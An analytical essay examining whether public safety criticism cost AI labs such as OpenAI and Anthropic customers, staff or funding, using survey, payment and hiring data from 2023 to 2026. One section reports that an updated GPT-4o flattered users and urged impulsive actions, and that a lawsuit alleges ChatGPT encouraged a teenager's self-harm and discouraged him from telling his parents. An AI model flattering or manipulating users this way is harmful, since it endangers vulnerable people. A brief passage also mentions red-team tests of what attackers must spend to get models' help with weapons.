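# Has safety criticism cost AI labs customers, staff or funding?

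## The claim and the figures that could test it

A handful of companies build the most capable AI systems. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, Google DeepMind makes Gemini and Elon Musk's xAI makes Grok. Meta, the French company Mistral and several Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek, compete with them. These companies attract safety criticism, which here means public complaints about how a lab handles risks or harms from its AI. It comes from employees who resign, outside researchers, campaigners, users and people who sue. Some complaints concern harm that has already happened, such as a chatbot's alleged part in a user's suicide, while others are about the chance that future systems escape human control.

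Some people who worry about AI argue that criticism is risky because, if it weakens the more careful labs, customers, engineers and money will move to less careful ones. Seven episodes between 2023 and November 2026 give some evidence on whether that happens. Three involve OpenAI: the board crisis of 2023 and the safety resignations of 2024; the lawsuits of 2025 over harm to ChatGPT users; and a 2026 boycott over a Pentagon contract. Three involve Anthropic: penalties from the US government; a long run of criticism from safety advocates; and the AI incidents and resignation of summer 2026. The seventh is the series of scandals around xAI's Grok.

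### What people claim, and what critics reply

A writer who posts as awestover gives one of the plainest versions, calling it a mistake to have been "too critical of Anthropic specifically". In awestover's view, engineers who insist on making AI more capable, and won't switch to safety work or leave the field, should do it at Anthropic, with DeepMind as second choice. Awestover's reasons are that both companies have safety teams, a better safety culture and a record of sacrifices that signal they care. This is a view about where engineers should work, not about whether criticism has ever changed where one works.

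Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, defended Anthropic in October 2025, after the White House adviser David Sacks accused the company of fear-mongering. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* quotes Hoffman calling Anthropic "one of the good guys" and complaining that some other labs clearly disregard safety, apparently referring to xAI. Hoffman was responding to Sacks's view that Anthropic talked too much about danger, but his defence also applies to criticism from people who think labs neglect safety.

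In Philipp Dubach's summary of the underlying premise, a lab that cares about safety has to compete at the frontier, because otherwise labs that care less will set it. On this premise, being at the frontier lets the lab publish its safety practices, hire the best alignment researchers (people who try to make AI systems do what their makers intend) and speak to governments with some authority.

The strongest version of the claim is that a reputation for care helps an AI lab attract customers who fear scandal, researchers who could earn as much elsewhere, and investors who expect regulation. On this view, well-informed critics can do more damage to a careful lab than to a careless one, because the careless lab has no such reputation to lose. When a careful lab's reputation suffers, its customers move to competitors with comparable models, some of which take fewer precautions. Even entirely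 accurate criticism could therefore increase the risk that worries the critics.

Anthropic and its opponents both seem to think that the company's reputation helps its business. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that the company's filing for its share sale lists the reputation of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the risks to the business. That is weak evidence, since companies put almost anything in such lists. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a November 2026 declaration with Nobel laureates and Fields medallists among its signatories, charges that Anthropic "uses safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public". Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, noted that the statement was published a day before the company's shares were due to start trading. The timing suggests that the signatories wanted investors to hear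 the charge. Constantin named the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, as the organiser, but the center's own *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) describes it as having joined the coalition.

Critics mainly reply that even if Anthropic is better than its rivals, that is no reason to go easy on it. The campaigner Holly Elmore, in *Anthropic delenda est*, argues that a self-proclaimed good company in a bad industry protects the bad ones, because people who would otherwise oppose the whole industry hold back when one member looks decent. If Elmore is right, silence about Anthropic also helps less careful developers, so anyone weighing the harm from criticism has to weigh the harm from silence too.

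Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, addresses the premise that a lab may race if it does so more safely than its competitors. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), Soares is not certain whether this is moral, but argues that a company that does it also has a duty to do everything it can to change the circumstances that force the race. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that a lab can be the best available and still fall short of what the situation requires.

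These replies all concern what follows from the claim, not whether its facts are true. Someone could accept that criticism sends customers to xAI and still think the criticism is worth making. But if criticism doesn't send customers anywhere, the case for restraint loses its factual basis, whatever one thinks of Elmore's argument.

### Four links

The factual part is a chain, and every link has to hold.

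1. The criticism reaches buyers, staff or investors.
2. Some of them act on it, by cancelling, resigning, turning down a job or declining to invest.
3. The lab ends up worse off than it would have been otherwise.
4. What it loses goes to less careful developers.

Criticism that circulates only among AI researchers does not affect a bank's purchasing department. Buyers may also read the criticism and still renew because the model writes good code. If some do cancel, the lab may lose nothing overall, because the same publicity brought in new customers or because demand already exceeded its computing capacity. Finally, a lab can lose a lot of business to a rival that is just as careful, in which case the critics have hurt one company without much changing how careful labs are in general.

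The chain holds only if all four links hold, so moderate doubts about each add up to a large doubt about the whole. Someone who gives each link a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole chain about 24%.

A weaker claim, which doesn't need the last link, is that a careful lab that loses revenue has less to spend on safety research and less standing with governments, wherever the revenue went. That may well be true, and it fits Dubach's account of why the frontier matters, but it is no longer a claim about helping careless rivals.

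### Worse off than what?

To tell whether criticism left a lab worse off, we would have to compare its customers, staff or funding with what they would have been without the criticism. Nobody can observe that counterfactual. There are also confounders, which are other causes acting at the same time, such as a new model, a price cut or a government order. These occur almost weekly in the AI industry.

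Suppose a lab has 1,000 customers when a scandal breaks and 1,500 a year later. If it would have reached 1,600 without the scandal, it lost 100 customers because of it, despite growing by half. Most of those 100 never signed up, so they don't appear in any count of cancellations. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) gives a real example of growth during a backlash. In July 2026 Anthropic faced criticism over its prices and restrictions, yet its business customers kept paying and it had reached a valuation of $965 billion. Those facts rule out a collapse, but Anthropic might still have been worth more if it had faced less criticism.

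A lab can lose market share while gaining customers, so reading a falling share as a loss is the opposite mistake. Market share is one company's part of total usage or spending. Say the lab with 1,000 customers began with half of a 2,000-customer market. If the market doubled while the lab grew to 1,500 customers, its share would fall from 50% to 37.5% even if no customers left.

OpenAI's figures for autumn 2026 show how far share and use can part. Ramp, a company that provides corporate cards and bill payment, tracks what some of its customers spend on tokens, the fragments of text by which labs meter the use of their models. Between the weeks ending September 25 and October 23, OpenAI's share of that spending dropped from 44.2% to 35.1%. On its face that is a rout. But the total volume of tokens grew by 37.1%, and OpenAI's share of the volume slipped only from 40.2% to 37.2%, so these firms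 used about a quarter more of OpenAI's tokens than they had four weeks before. OpenAI did take in roughly 14% less money from them. A lower average price per token accounts for that without any customer having walked out. (The sample covers only firms that use one Ramp product, and Ramp warns that it doesn't represent all AI spending by its customers.)

Analysts can estimate how a lab would have done without the criticism in two ways. They can project its earlier growth forward and check whether the actual figure falls below the projection, or they can compare the lab with a rival that wasn't criticized. The second method can overstate the loss when customers switch between the two labs. If 100 customers leave the criticized lab for its rival, the gap between them widens by 200, although the criticized lab lost only 100.

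A separate measure, the diversion ratio, is the fraction of a lab's lost customers or staff that goes to a particular rival. Competition authorities use the same idea for customers when they judge mergers. If a careful lab lost 100 customers, and 70 went to a similar lab, 20 went to a less careful one and 10 stopped buying AI, the diversion ratio to the less careful lab would be 20%. Even if criticism caused every departure, the less careful lab would have gained one customer for every five the careful lab lost.

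It probably didn't cause all of them. Say 60 would have left anyway, over price or a rival's better model, and 40 left because of the criticism. The two groups may choose quite differently:

| | To a similar lab | To a less careful lab | Stopped buying | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would have left anyway | 40 | 18 | 2 | 60 |
| Left because of the criticism | 30 | 2 | 8 | 40 |
| All who left | 70 | 20 | 10 | 100 |

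The diversion ratio that matters for the claim is 2 in 40, or 5%, but an observer who sees only the bottom row would report 20%. Customers who leave a lab over safety have some reason to avoid a lab with a worse record, which should lower the ratio. The ratio could also rise if disappointed customers conclude that all the labs are alike and buy the cheapest. Public data almost never separate customers who leave over safety from those who leave for other reasons.

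Customers also differ widely in how much they spend, so losing one of the biggest spenders can reduce a lab's revenue more than losing hundreds of ordinary customers. Among American firms that pay for AI, the top 1% spend a median of $9,567.53 per employee per month, compared with $15.70 for the median firm, according to Ramp.

### Who counts the customers, staff and money

Two venture capital firms publish widely quoted surveys of corporate technology buyers. Menlo Ventures asks companies which models they use and what they spend, and uses the answers to estimate market shares. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) asks technology chiefs at large companies which suppliers they use and where they expect to spend more. Menlo has invested in Anthropic and a16z in OpenAI, so each firm benefits if the company it backs appears to be winning. That doesn't make the answers false, but each firm picks the respondents,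 words the questions and chooses the headline. Their findings deserve most weight when they go against the firm's own investment or when the two firms agree.

The samples are also small, from about a hundred respondents to several hundred. Even a random sample of 100 can be off by ten points either way. If a scandal drove away 3% of a lab's customers, the loss would be too small to detect in a sample that size.

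Ramp measures payments instead of opinions. Its adoption rate is the share of sampled businesses that pay a given AI company in a given month. The sample now covers more than 85,000 American firms, so sampling error is negligible, but a sample that large can still be biased. Ramp says software startups make up under 10% of its active customers and that professional services, health care, manufacturing and construction are among the larger groups, so the sample may be less tilted to technology firms than people often say. Ramp acknowledges that its customers grow faster than the average American business and adopt new technology more readily, and that most American firms are smaller than its typical customer. Such customers probably change suppliers more easily than a county hospital does. If so, Ramp's figures should exaggerate how fast businesses react to anything, including criticism.

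Adoption rates don't sum to 100%, because one business can pay several labs. In September 2026, 43.8% of the sample paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI, and 55.9% paid for any AI. At least 28.5% must therefore have paid both, or about two thirds of Anthropic's customers in the sample. For those firms, "switching" mostly means moving work between suppliers they already pay. The adoption rate doesn't measure that shift, because a firm that cuts its Claude bill by 90% still counts as an Anthropic customer.

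Payment records also miss some AI use. Ramp's data omit free tools and employees' use of personal accounts. JPMorganChase's *Understanding AI use by small businesses* also covers only paid services, and it excludes AI features inside other software. A company that switched from ChatGPT to the Gemini features in its Google office software could therefore appear to have stopped using AI. JPMorganChase's count of "adopters" includes every business that has ever paid, so it cannot fall when customers leave, though its separate count of "users", firms that pay in a given period, can.

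Adoption rates from different sources are hard to compare. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* (2026) put the share of businesses using AI at 46.6%, after official estimates had stayed between 3% and 9% for two and a half years. The Census Bureau had asked firms about their use of AI, while Ramp had looked at what they paid for. Changes within one source are more reliable, but not completely so. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* announced a new method in June 2026 that captures more of large firms' spending on OpenAI and Anthropic, and the sample has since grown from about 70,000 firms to 85,000. Either change can move an adoption rate even if no firm changed supplier.

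Ramp sells software for managing AI spending and profits from the attention its figures attract. It says it refuses to sell the data to hedge funds. It has a product tie to Anthropic, whose *Ramp Data* add-on offers the figures to Claude users, but that gives Ramp no obvious reason to skew them.

The quickest consumer figures come from app analytics firms such as Sensor Tower and Appfigures, which estimate downloads, uninstalls and daily users and can detect a reaction within days. These firms sell subscriptions to their data, so they benefit from the publicity when the news reports a dramatic percentage. A percentage increase is hard to interpret without the normal rate. If one user in a thousand deletes an app on a normal day, a 200% jump in uninstalls means three in a thousand. Deleting an app also isn't the same as cancelling a subscription, and some people come back the next week.

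Staff figures mostly come from online professional profiles, which recruiting and investment firms collect in bulk. Two measures are common. The retention rate is the share of people hired in a given period who still work at the lab after a stated time. The arrivals-to-departures ratio is the number of people who join a lab divided by the number who leave it over the same period. A lab that is hiring fast will have a high ratio even if its safety team quits, because a new salesperson counts as much as a departing researcher. People update their profiles late or never, and a profile doesn't record why someone left. The firms that compile the figures make money by helping companies hire or by investing in them, so they have a financial interest in describing competition for staff as intense.

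Funding provides the least evidence. A private lab raises money a few times a year at most, and the usual figure is its post-money valuation, which is the value of the whole company including the money just raised. Investors who stayed away because of a safety scandal don't appear in any figures. Valuations also rise and fall with investors' general appetite for AI, so a change may have nothing to do with criticism of a particular lab. Publicly traded shares have a daily price, so an analyst can compare a lab's shares with the wider market on the day a criticism is made public. This test became possible for Anthropic only when it listed in November 2026, at the very end of the period.

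### Which labs count as careful

"Careful lab" and "less careful developer" are relative labels that someone has to assign. The best-known attempt is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The July 2026 edition, its newest, covers nine companies. The institute gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms, governance and "existential safety", which means preparation for extreme risks from future systems. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades for the areas they knew, and the institute averaged them on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

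| Developer | Score | Grade, summer 2026 | Grade, winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | none |

The widest gap between adjacent labs in the table is between Google DeepMind and Meta, so that is a reasonable place to draw the line. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are then the careful labs, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral are the clearest cases on the other side. No lab in the table did well. The panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their systems neared dangerous limits.

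There are good objections to the grades. The Future of Life Institute relies mainly on public documents and concedes that it can't verify what companies say about themselves, or easily tell poor safety from poor disclosure. Five companies answered its questionnaire. The four that didn't rank lowest, and some of their low marks may reflect not responding. One indicator gives credit for answering the questionnaire. Another gives credit for endorsing a 2025 statement that calls for prohibiting superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, which comes close to grading companies on whether they agree with campaigners. The experts set their own weights within each area, and their individual grades stay confidential. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) adds that the scores don't certify how safely any model performs in use.

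The institute isn't neutral about the labs, either. Its chair, Max Tegmark, signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, and the expert panel includes the heads of advocacy groups. Any resulting bias should count against Anthropic, but it still came first. The criticism and the ranking are compatible, since the highest grade was a C+.

Tests of the models themselves give a partly different order. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research group FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to get four leading models to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards did better than xAI's and Google's. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, described a tracker of how models behave when they act on their own. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, did worst. xAI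 does badly in both the *Index* and FAR.AI's test, while Google's place depends on the measure used.

The hardest case to classify is a customer who moves from Anthropic to OpenAI. By overall score, that is a small step down. On existential safety, the area closest to what many critics worry about, both companies have a D+. Yet awestover puts OpenAI well behind Anthropic and DeepMind, and anyone who agrees will count the move as the harm the claim predicts. If the line is drawn below Google DeepMind, it counts as a move between similar labs. Much of the disagreement over the claim could depend on where people draw that line.

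Criticism can also change a lab's grade, because the people who grade labs read the news. A lab may seem less careful to them partly because of a recent scandal, so the fairest grade to use is the one it held before the scandal. The *Index* has no such grade for OpenAI's board crisis or the resignations of early 2024, because its first edition came out in December 2024.

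## OpenAI after the 2023 board crisis and the 2024 safety resignations

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI was a nonprofit with a commercial arm, and most of its directors held no shares. The directors said that day that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (OpenAI, 2023), but gave no examples. Nearly all the staff threatened to quit, Microsoft offered Altman a job, and on November 21 the directors agreed to take him back. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two directors with ties to the AI safety movement, left the board. So did Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had backed the dismissal and then publicly regretted it.

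People still disagree about how far the crisis was about safety. *Company that created ChatGPT is thrown into turmoil* (2023), an Associated Press account in The Philadelphia Inquirer, described a conflict partly about how to build AI smarter than humans. But WilmerHale, a law firm hired by the new board, found that the old board had lost trust in Altman and had not acted "out of concerns regarding product safety or security", according to a summary OpenAI released in March 2024. Toner said on a podcast in May 2024 that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Both accounts could be true, since directors can stop trusting what an executive tells them about safety without thinking the current product is dangerous. However, customers in November 2023 saw a boardroom fight with no stated safety complaint, so the crisis is a poor test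 of the effects of safety criticism.

In 2023 OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team to work out how to control systems smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team, both resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and OpenAI dissolved the team. The same week, Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticize it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Chief executive Sam Altman apologized and the company dropped the clause. In June, 13 current and former AI lab employees, 11 of them from OpenAI, published a letter asking for the right to warn the public about risks.

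### What customers did in the crisis

The Information reported that more than 100 OpenAI customers contacted Anthropic over the weekend after the dismissal, while others approached Google Cloud and the Canadian developer Cohere. Many considered Microsoft's Azure service, which sold OpenAI's own models, so they were evidently happy with the models but worried about the company. PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Shakeup Has Companies Seeking Alternatives* cited a CNBC report that some startups were considering relying less on OpenAI.

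Altman told staff in a memo, which OpenAI published on his return, that the company "did not lose a single customer". That can't be literally true of a product with millions of subscribers, and he wrote it too early to count any firm that let its contract run out the next spring. It is believable for large business accounts during the two weeks of the crisis, because few companies can replace a software supplier that quickly.

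By March 2024 Scott Bickley, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, thought businesses were willing to move on from the board crisis. He told CIO Dive that the new directors should reassure technology chiefs that "adults are now running the company", instead of academics and technologists with esoteric agendas. If many buyers agreed, removing the safety-minded directors made OpenAI more attractive to them.

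A survey from the same month fits this. For *16 Changes to the Way Enterprises Are Building and Buying Generative AI*, Wang and Xu (2024) surveyed 70 business leaders for a16z and interviewed dozens more, a few months after the crisis. OpenAI still had by far the largest share of models in production. Companies said they were using several suppliers to match models to tasks, keep up with a fast-moving field and avoid depending on one vendor. The crisis may have increased that last worry but can't have started it, because 60% of companies were already using more than one model according to *2023* (Tully, Ionita and Xiao, 2023), the first of Menlo's annual reports on business AI, published a week before the dismissal.

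### Menlo's market shares, 2023 to 2025

OpenAI's market share fell later, and Menlo's series is the usual evidence for this. The figures below are percentages of businesses' use of, or spending on, large language models.

| Period | Who answered | What "share" meant | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Probably 453 executives in the US and Europe | Not defined | 50 | 12 | 7 |
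| September–October 2024 | 600 US technology buyers at firms with 50 or more employees | Not defined | 34 | 24 | 12 |
| June–July 2025 | 150 technical decision-makers at large firms and startups | Usage | 25 | 32 | 20 |
| November 2025 | 495 US decision-makers | Estimated spending | 27 | 40 | 21 |

The first row is the least reliable. The text of the 2023 report gives no shares for individual companies, and the 50% figure comes from Menlo Ventures' *2024* (2024). Menlo later dated the figure to "the end of 2023", which would put it after the crisis, but the survey behind the 2023 report came before the crisis. The series therefore doesn't allow a comparison of OpenAI's position just before and just after the dismissal.

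The definition of share also changes between reports. In its mid-2025 update, Menlo Ventures (2025) defined share as usage, "not spend", and compared OpenAI's 25% with the 50% of 2023 as if both were usage. Five months later, Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025), in *2025*, put Anthropic at 40% of spending and compared that with the same earlier figures of 24% and 12%. This comparison treated the earlier figures as spending, although no one had asked the earlier respondents a new question.

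This matters most for the last step. Shares of usage and spending differ whenever prices do. If Anthropic had 32% of usage and charged 40% more per unit than everyone else, its share of spending would be about 40%. That would account for its whole rise from July to November 2025, even if no customer had switched. The method may have changed less than the labels "usage" and "spending" suggest. In both surveys, Menlo asked firms what share of their AI work ran on each model and weighted the answers by the size of each firm's applications. In November it also checked the results against published financial figures. Either way, OpenAI's rise from 25% to 27% is not evidence of a recovery, especially since the earlier survey had only 150 respondents.

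The decline in OpenAI's share of the business market is more certain than the size of that share. Even a survey by a16z, which invests in OpenAI, showed it losing ground. That survey, *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026), put OpenAI at about 56% of spending, twice the 27% that Menlo had reported two months earlier. It sampled 100 very large companies and left out startups, including the coding startups that buy a great deal from Anthropic, which probably explains part of the gap.

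OpenAI's sales still grew. Menlo estimated that businesses spent $3.5 billion on access to models in 2024 and $12.5 billion in 2025. If Menlo's market shares reflect spending, OpenAI received about $1.2 billion in 2024 and $3.4 billion in 2025, while its share fell seven percentage points. Its share fell because spending on Anthropic's models grew faster, about sixfold.

Where the lost share went also counts against the claim that criticism helps careless developers. Between 2023 and 2024, OpenAI lost 16 percentage points of market share and Mistral lost one, while Anthropic gained 12 and Google gained five, according to NBC Miami's *Business spending on AI surged 500% this year to $13.8 billion* (2024). Meta's and Cohere's shares did not change. By late 2025, the combined share of all developers outside the top three had fallen from 31% to 12%, and Chinese open-weight models accounted for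 1% of the market. These are net changes, so some customers may have moved from OpenAI to a less careful developer while others moved the opposite way. But as a group, the developers that the Future of Life Institute grades lowest lost market share.

### The resignations or the new model

Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet on June 20, 2024, about five weeks after Leike's public complaint. Menlo's next annual survey didn't open until late September, so both events fell between the same two surveys. The survey data alone therefore can't show which of them caused the drop from 50% to 34%.

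Menlo attributes Claude's adoption to the quality of the model. Tim Tully, a partner there, told CNBC that developers choose whatever fits their use best, "and that's likely Claude 3.5". Tully was guessing, but a16z, which has the opposite stake, gave the same explanation. The technology chiefs in its 2026 survey said they adopted Claude because its capabilities had improved rapidly since the second half of 2024.

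The pattern of switching also points to a better coding model rather than a loss of trust in OpenAI. By mid-2025 Anthropic had 42% of the coding market to OpenAI's 21%, and by the end of the year 54% to 21%. But in a16z's survey OpenAI still led in general chatbots, company knowledge search and customer support. Companies that distrusted OpenAI would probably have dropped it for those uses too, especially customer service, where mistakes are public.

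Anthropic's share kept rising through 2025, though news of the resignations had faded over the summer of 2024. Menlo attributes the later gains to the releases of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February and Claude 4 in May. OpenAI still faced criticism in 2025, so a slow loss of trust can't be ruled out. But buyers can switch models fast enough for a new release to matter within one survey interval, since 45% of Anthropic's users were on Claude 4 Sonnet a month after Claude 4 came out.

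Before June 2024, the same logic favored OpenAI. Sarah Wang of a16z told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI had been hard to dislodge because it was first and because, for most of the previous year, buyers had considered GPT-4 the best model. If she is right, OpenAI kept its customers through the board crisis because no competitor offered a clearly better model, and it lost share when one did.

The best evidence that the criticism cost OpenAI customers is Menlo's 2024 survey, in which "safety and security" was the most common motive for changing models, at 46%. But Menlo combined the two in one answer, and most companies are probably more worried about data leaks. Businesses' trust in the big labs also rose over the period that included the resignations. About 40% of the companies a16z surveyed in March 2024 were comfortable buying directly from a lab instead of through a cloud provider, and by January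 2026 about 80% were.

Moreover, only 11% of Menlo's respondents in mid-2025 had changed supplier in the past year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from their existing supplier. OpenAI probably lost share mainly because buyers gave new work to other suppliers. Safety fears could also have influenced that choice, but some buyer would probably have said so, and neither survey firm reports one who chose Claude because Leike resigned.

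### Whose side the staff were on

Fortune (2023) reported that more than 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter on November 20, 2023, threatening to resign. They told the directors "you are incapable of overseeing OpenAI" (InformationWeek, *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*) and said they might join a new Microsoft subsidiary. Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, offered to match the pay of any OpenAI researcher who joined his company.

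In the largest threatened walkout in the industry's history, 91% of OpenAI's staff signed a letter opposing the board that had tried to restrain the chief executive. The signers were not necessarily indifferent to safety. Sutskever was among them, and Leike publicly called on the board to resign. Both had left OpenAI six months later.

Some of the unanimity was about money, because employees were in the middle of selling shares to outside investors and the crisis could have stopped the sale. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip*, which relayed reporting by Business Insider, quoted a former employee who called the threat "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked". Wccftech, drawing on the same reporting, added that some people felt pressured to sign and that a current employee said nobody wanted to work at Microsoft. The letter therefore shows that the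 staff wanted Altman back and wanted to protect their shares. It is poor evidence of how many would have left, and even poorer evidence of what they thought about risk.

Altman could soon write that OpenAI hadn't lost "a single employee". That stopped being true in 2024, and the losses were concentrated among people who worked on safety. Six of the best known left that year:

| Name | Work at OpenAI | Left in 2024 | Next |
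|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Governance research | April | Founded the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist, joint head of Superalignment | May | Co-founded the lab Safe Superintelligence |
| Jan Leike | Joint head of Superalignment | May | Anthropic |
| John Schulman | Co-founder, alignment research | August | Anthropic, then the startup Thinking Machines Lab in 2025 |
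| Miles Brundage | Adviser on readiness for advanced AI | October | Independent policy research |
| Lilian Weng | Head of safety research | November | Co-founded Thinking Machines Lab |

Of the six famous people who left OpenAI, two joined the lab with the best safety grades, two left AI development, and two started companies that the Future of Life Institute hasn't graded. None went to xAI, Meta or a Chinese developer. These six are a small and unrepresentative sample, so a fuller count of how staff move between labs needs other data. Kokotajlo estimated that about half of the roughly 30 people at OpenAI who worked on the long-term dangers of AI had left by August 2024.

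OpenAI did lose staff, and the loss was heavy for a team of 30. It is much less clear whether criticism caused it. Leike and Kokotajlo left because of how they thought OpenAI was behaving, and their criticism came out of the same disagreement. If they had kept quiet, OpenAI would have had better press, but they would still have left. Anyone driven out by the criticism itself would be among those who left after May, and the evidence about those departures is thin. Schulman wrote when he left that a lack of support for alignment research was not the reason. Brundage wanted more freedom to publish.

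Publicity could have made departures more likely in one way. After Vox exposed the exit agreements and OpenAI dropped them, an unhappy employee could resign, speak up and keep their shares. Nobody knows how many people left because of this change.

The board crisis, the resignations and the criticism evidently didn't stop OpenAI from hiring. The company had grown from 770 employees to more than 1,700 by September 2024, according to The New York Times.

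### What investors paid

The board crisis interrupted a sale of employees' shares. Thrive Capital and possibly others had offered a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Fortune (2023) reported on November 20 that they had not yet sent the money, so they could still back out. In February 2024, The New York Times reported that the sale had closed at a valuation of $80 billion or more. The crisis therefore lowered the price by a few percent at most, and perhaps not at all.

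During the crisis, investors directed their anger at the board. Fortune (2023) reported that some considered suing over Altman's dismissal. Microsoft had put $13 billion into OpenAI and could hire his team if the company collapsed, but the other investors would have been left with very little.

On October 2, 2024, OpenAI announced that it had raised $6.6 billion at a post-money valuation of $157 billion. Thrive led the round, and Microsoft, Nvidia and SoftBank took part. The announcement came less than five months after the safety resignations and a week after Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, said she was leaving. Excluding the new money, the valuation was $150.4 billion, 75% higher than the one under discussion when the board dismissed Altman.

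The investors set terms, but none of the reported ones concerned safety. According to Reuters, they could ask for their money back if OpenAI failed to become a conventional for-profit company within two years and lift its cap on investors' returns. Investors who had watched the nonprofit board suddenly fire the chief executive wanted that board to have less power. OpenAI asked the investors not to fund five rivals, including Anthropic, xAI and Sutskever's new company.

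Those terms meant that critics could put the investment at risk by blocking the restructuring. In 2025 a group that included former employees asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block it. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune that some of these former employees now worked at Anthropic, and the group replied that none of its signatories from OpenAI did. OpenAI agreed that the nonprofit would keep control, completed a modified restructuring in October 2025, and kept its investors.

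OpenAI's valuation grew slightly faster than that of Anthropic, which had attracted far less safety criticism. Anthropic's rose from about $18 billion at the start of 2024 to $61.5 billion in March 2025, a little over threefold, while OpenAI's rose from $86 billion to $300 billion over nearly the same period, about three and a half times. If safety criticism lowered OpenAI's valuation, it lowered Anthropic's at least as much. According to Sacra's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI*, OpenAI's revenue grew about fourfold to $4 billion in 2024, so the ratio of its valuation to its revenue fell from roughly 86 to 39. That ratio normally falls as a young company grows, and OpenAI was losing $5 billion a year, so the drop is weak evidence that the criticism lowered its valuation.

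Staff losses are the only kind with direct evidence. The evidence is strong that OpenAI lost much of its long-term safety group, but weak that public criticism was the cause. OpenAI also lost 16 points of market share in 2024, but a competitor's better coding model could explain the timing and pattern of that fall without any contribution from safety worries. Those worries may have accounted for a point or two, an effect too small for Menlo's surveys to detect. OpenAI's case suggests that safety criticism did not reduce its funding.

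## OpenAI after the 2025 lawsuits over harm to ChatGPT users

In 2025 criticism of OpenAI shifted from future systems to a product that hundreds of millions of people already used. On April 25 the company updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and the new version flattered users and agreed with nearly anything. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admitted that the model had been "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions" and that this could pose risks to mental health.

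The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on August 26, 2025. Their *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (Raine and Raine, 2025) makes seven claims, including defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death. According to Tech Policy Press, they allege that GPT-4o fostered psychological dependence in their son and then gave him instructions and encouragement. Their lawyer said ChatGPT had also advised him against telling his parents.

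In its November 25 court response, OpenAI blamed "misuse" of ChatGPT and pointed to terms of use that forbid asking for advice about self-harm, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reported. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had directed Adam Raine to crisis lines and trusted people more than 100 times, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). Both this and the parents' allegations could be true, since the conversations went on for months. Plaintiffs had filed seven more suits earlier in November, over three suicides and four alleged psychotic episodes.

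Opponents of OpenAI's restructuring argued the same year that the nonprofit owed its duty to the public and had no right to give up control. OpenAI replied that the nonprofit would survive and benefit from owning part of a better-funded business.

### ChatGPT kept growing

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the end of March 2025. On August 4, three weeks before the Raine suit, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said it was on track to reach 700 million that week (quoted in Willison, 2025). Altman announced more than 800 million in early October (Tech.eu, *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman*, 2025), and by early December The Information put the number near 900 million.

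OpenAI had every reason to publicize these round numbers, but they allow a rough projection. Between the end of March and early August, ChatGPT added about 11 million weekly users every week. It continued at about that pace, reaching about 800 million in early October and just under 900 million in early December. If it had kept growing by the same percentage each week, it would have had about 970 million by December, at least 70 million more than it did.

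The steady pace is probably the fairer baseline, because ChatGPT was running out of new people to reach in rich countries. About 30% of internet users there already used it weekly by mid-2025, according to Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025). Epoch AI thought growth might have slowed after August, but it counted nearly 800 million users by then, well above Turley's 700 million. Most of the slowdown disappears if Turley's figure is the starting point.

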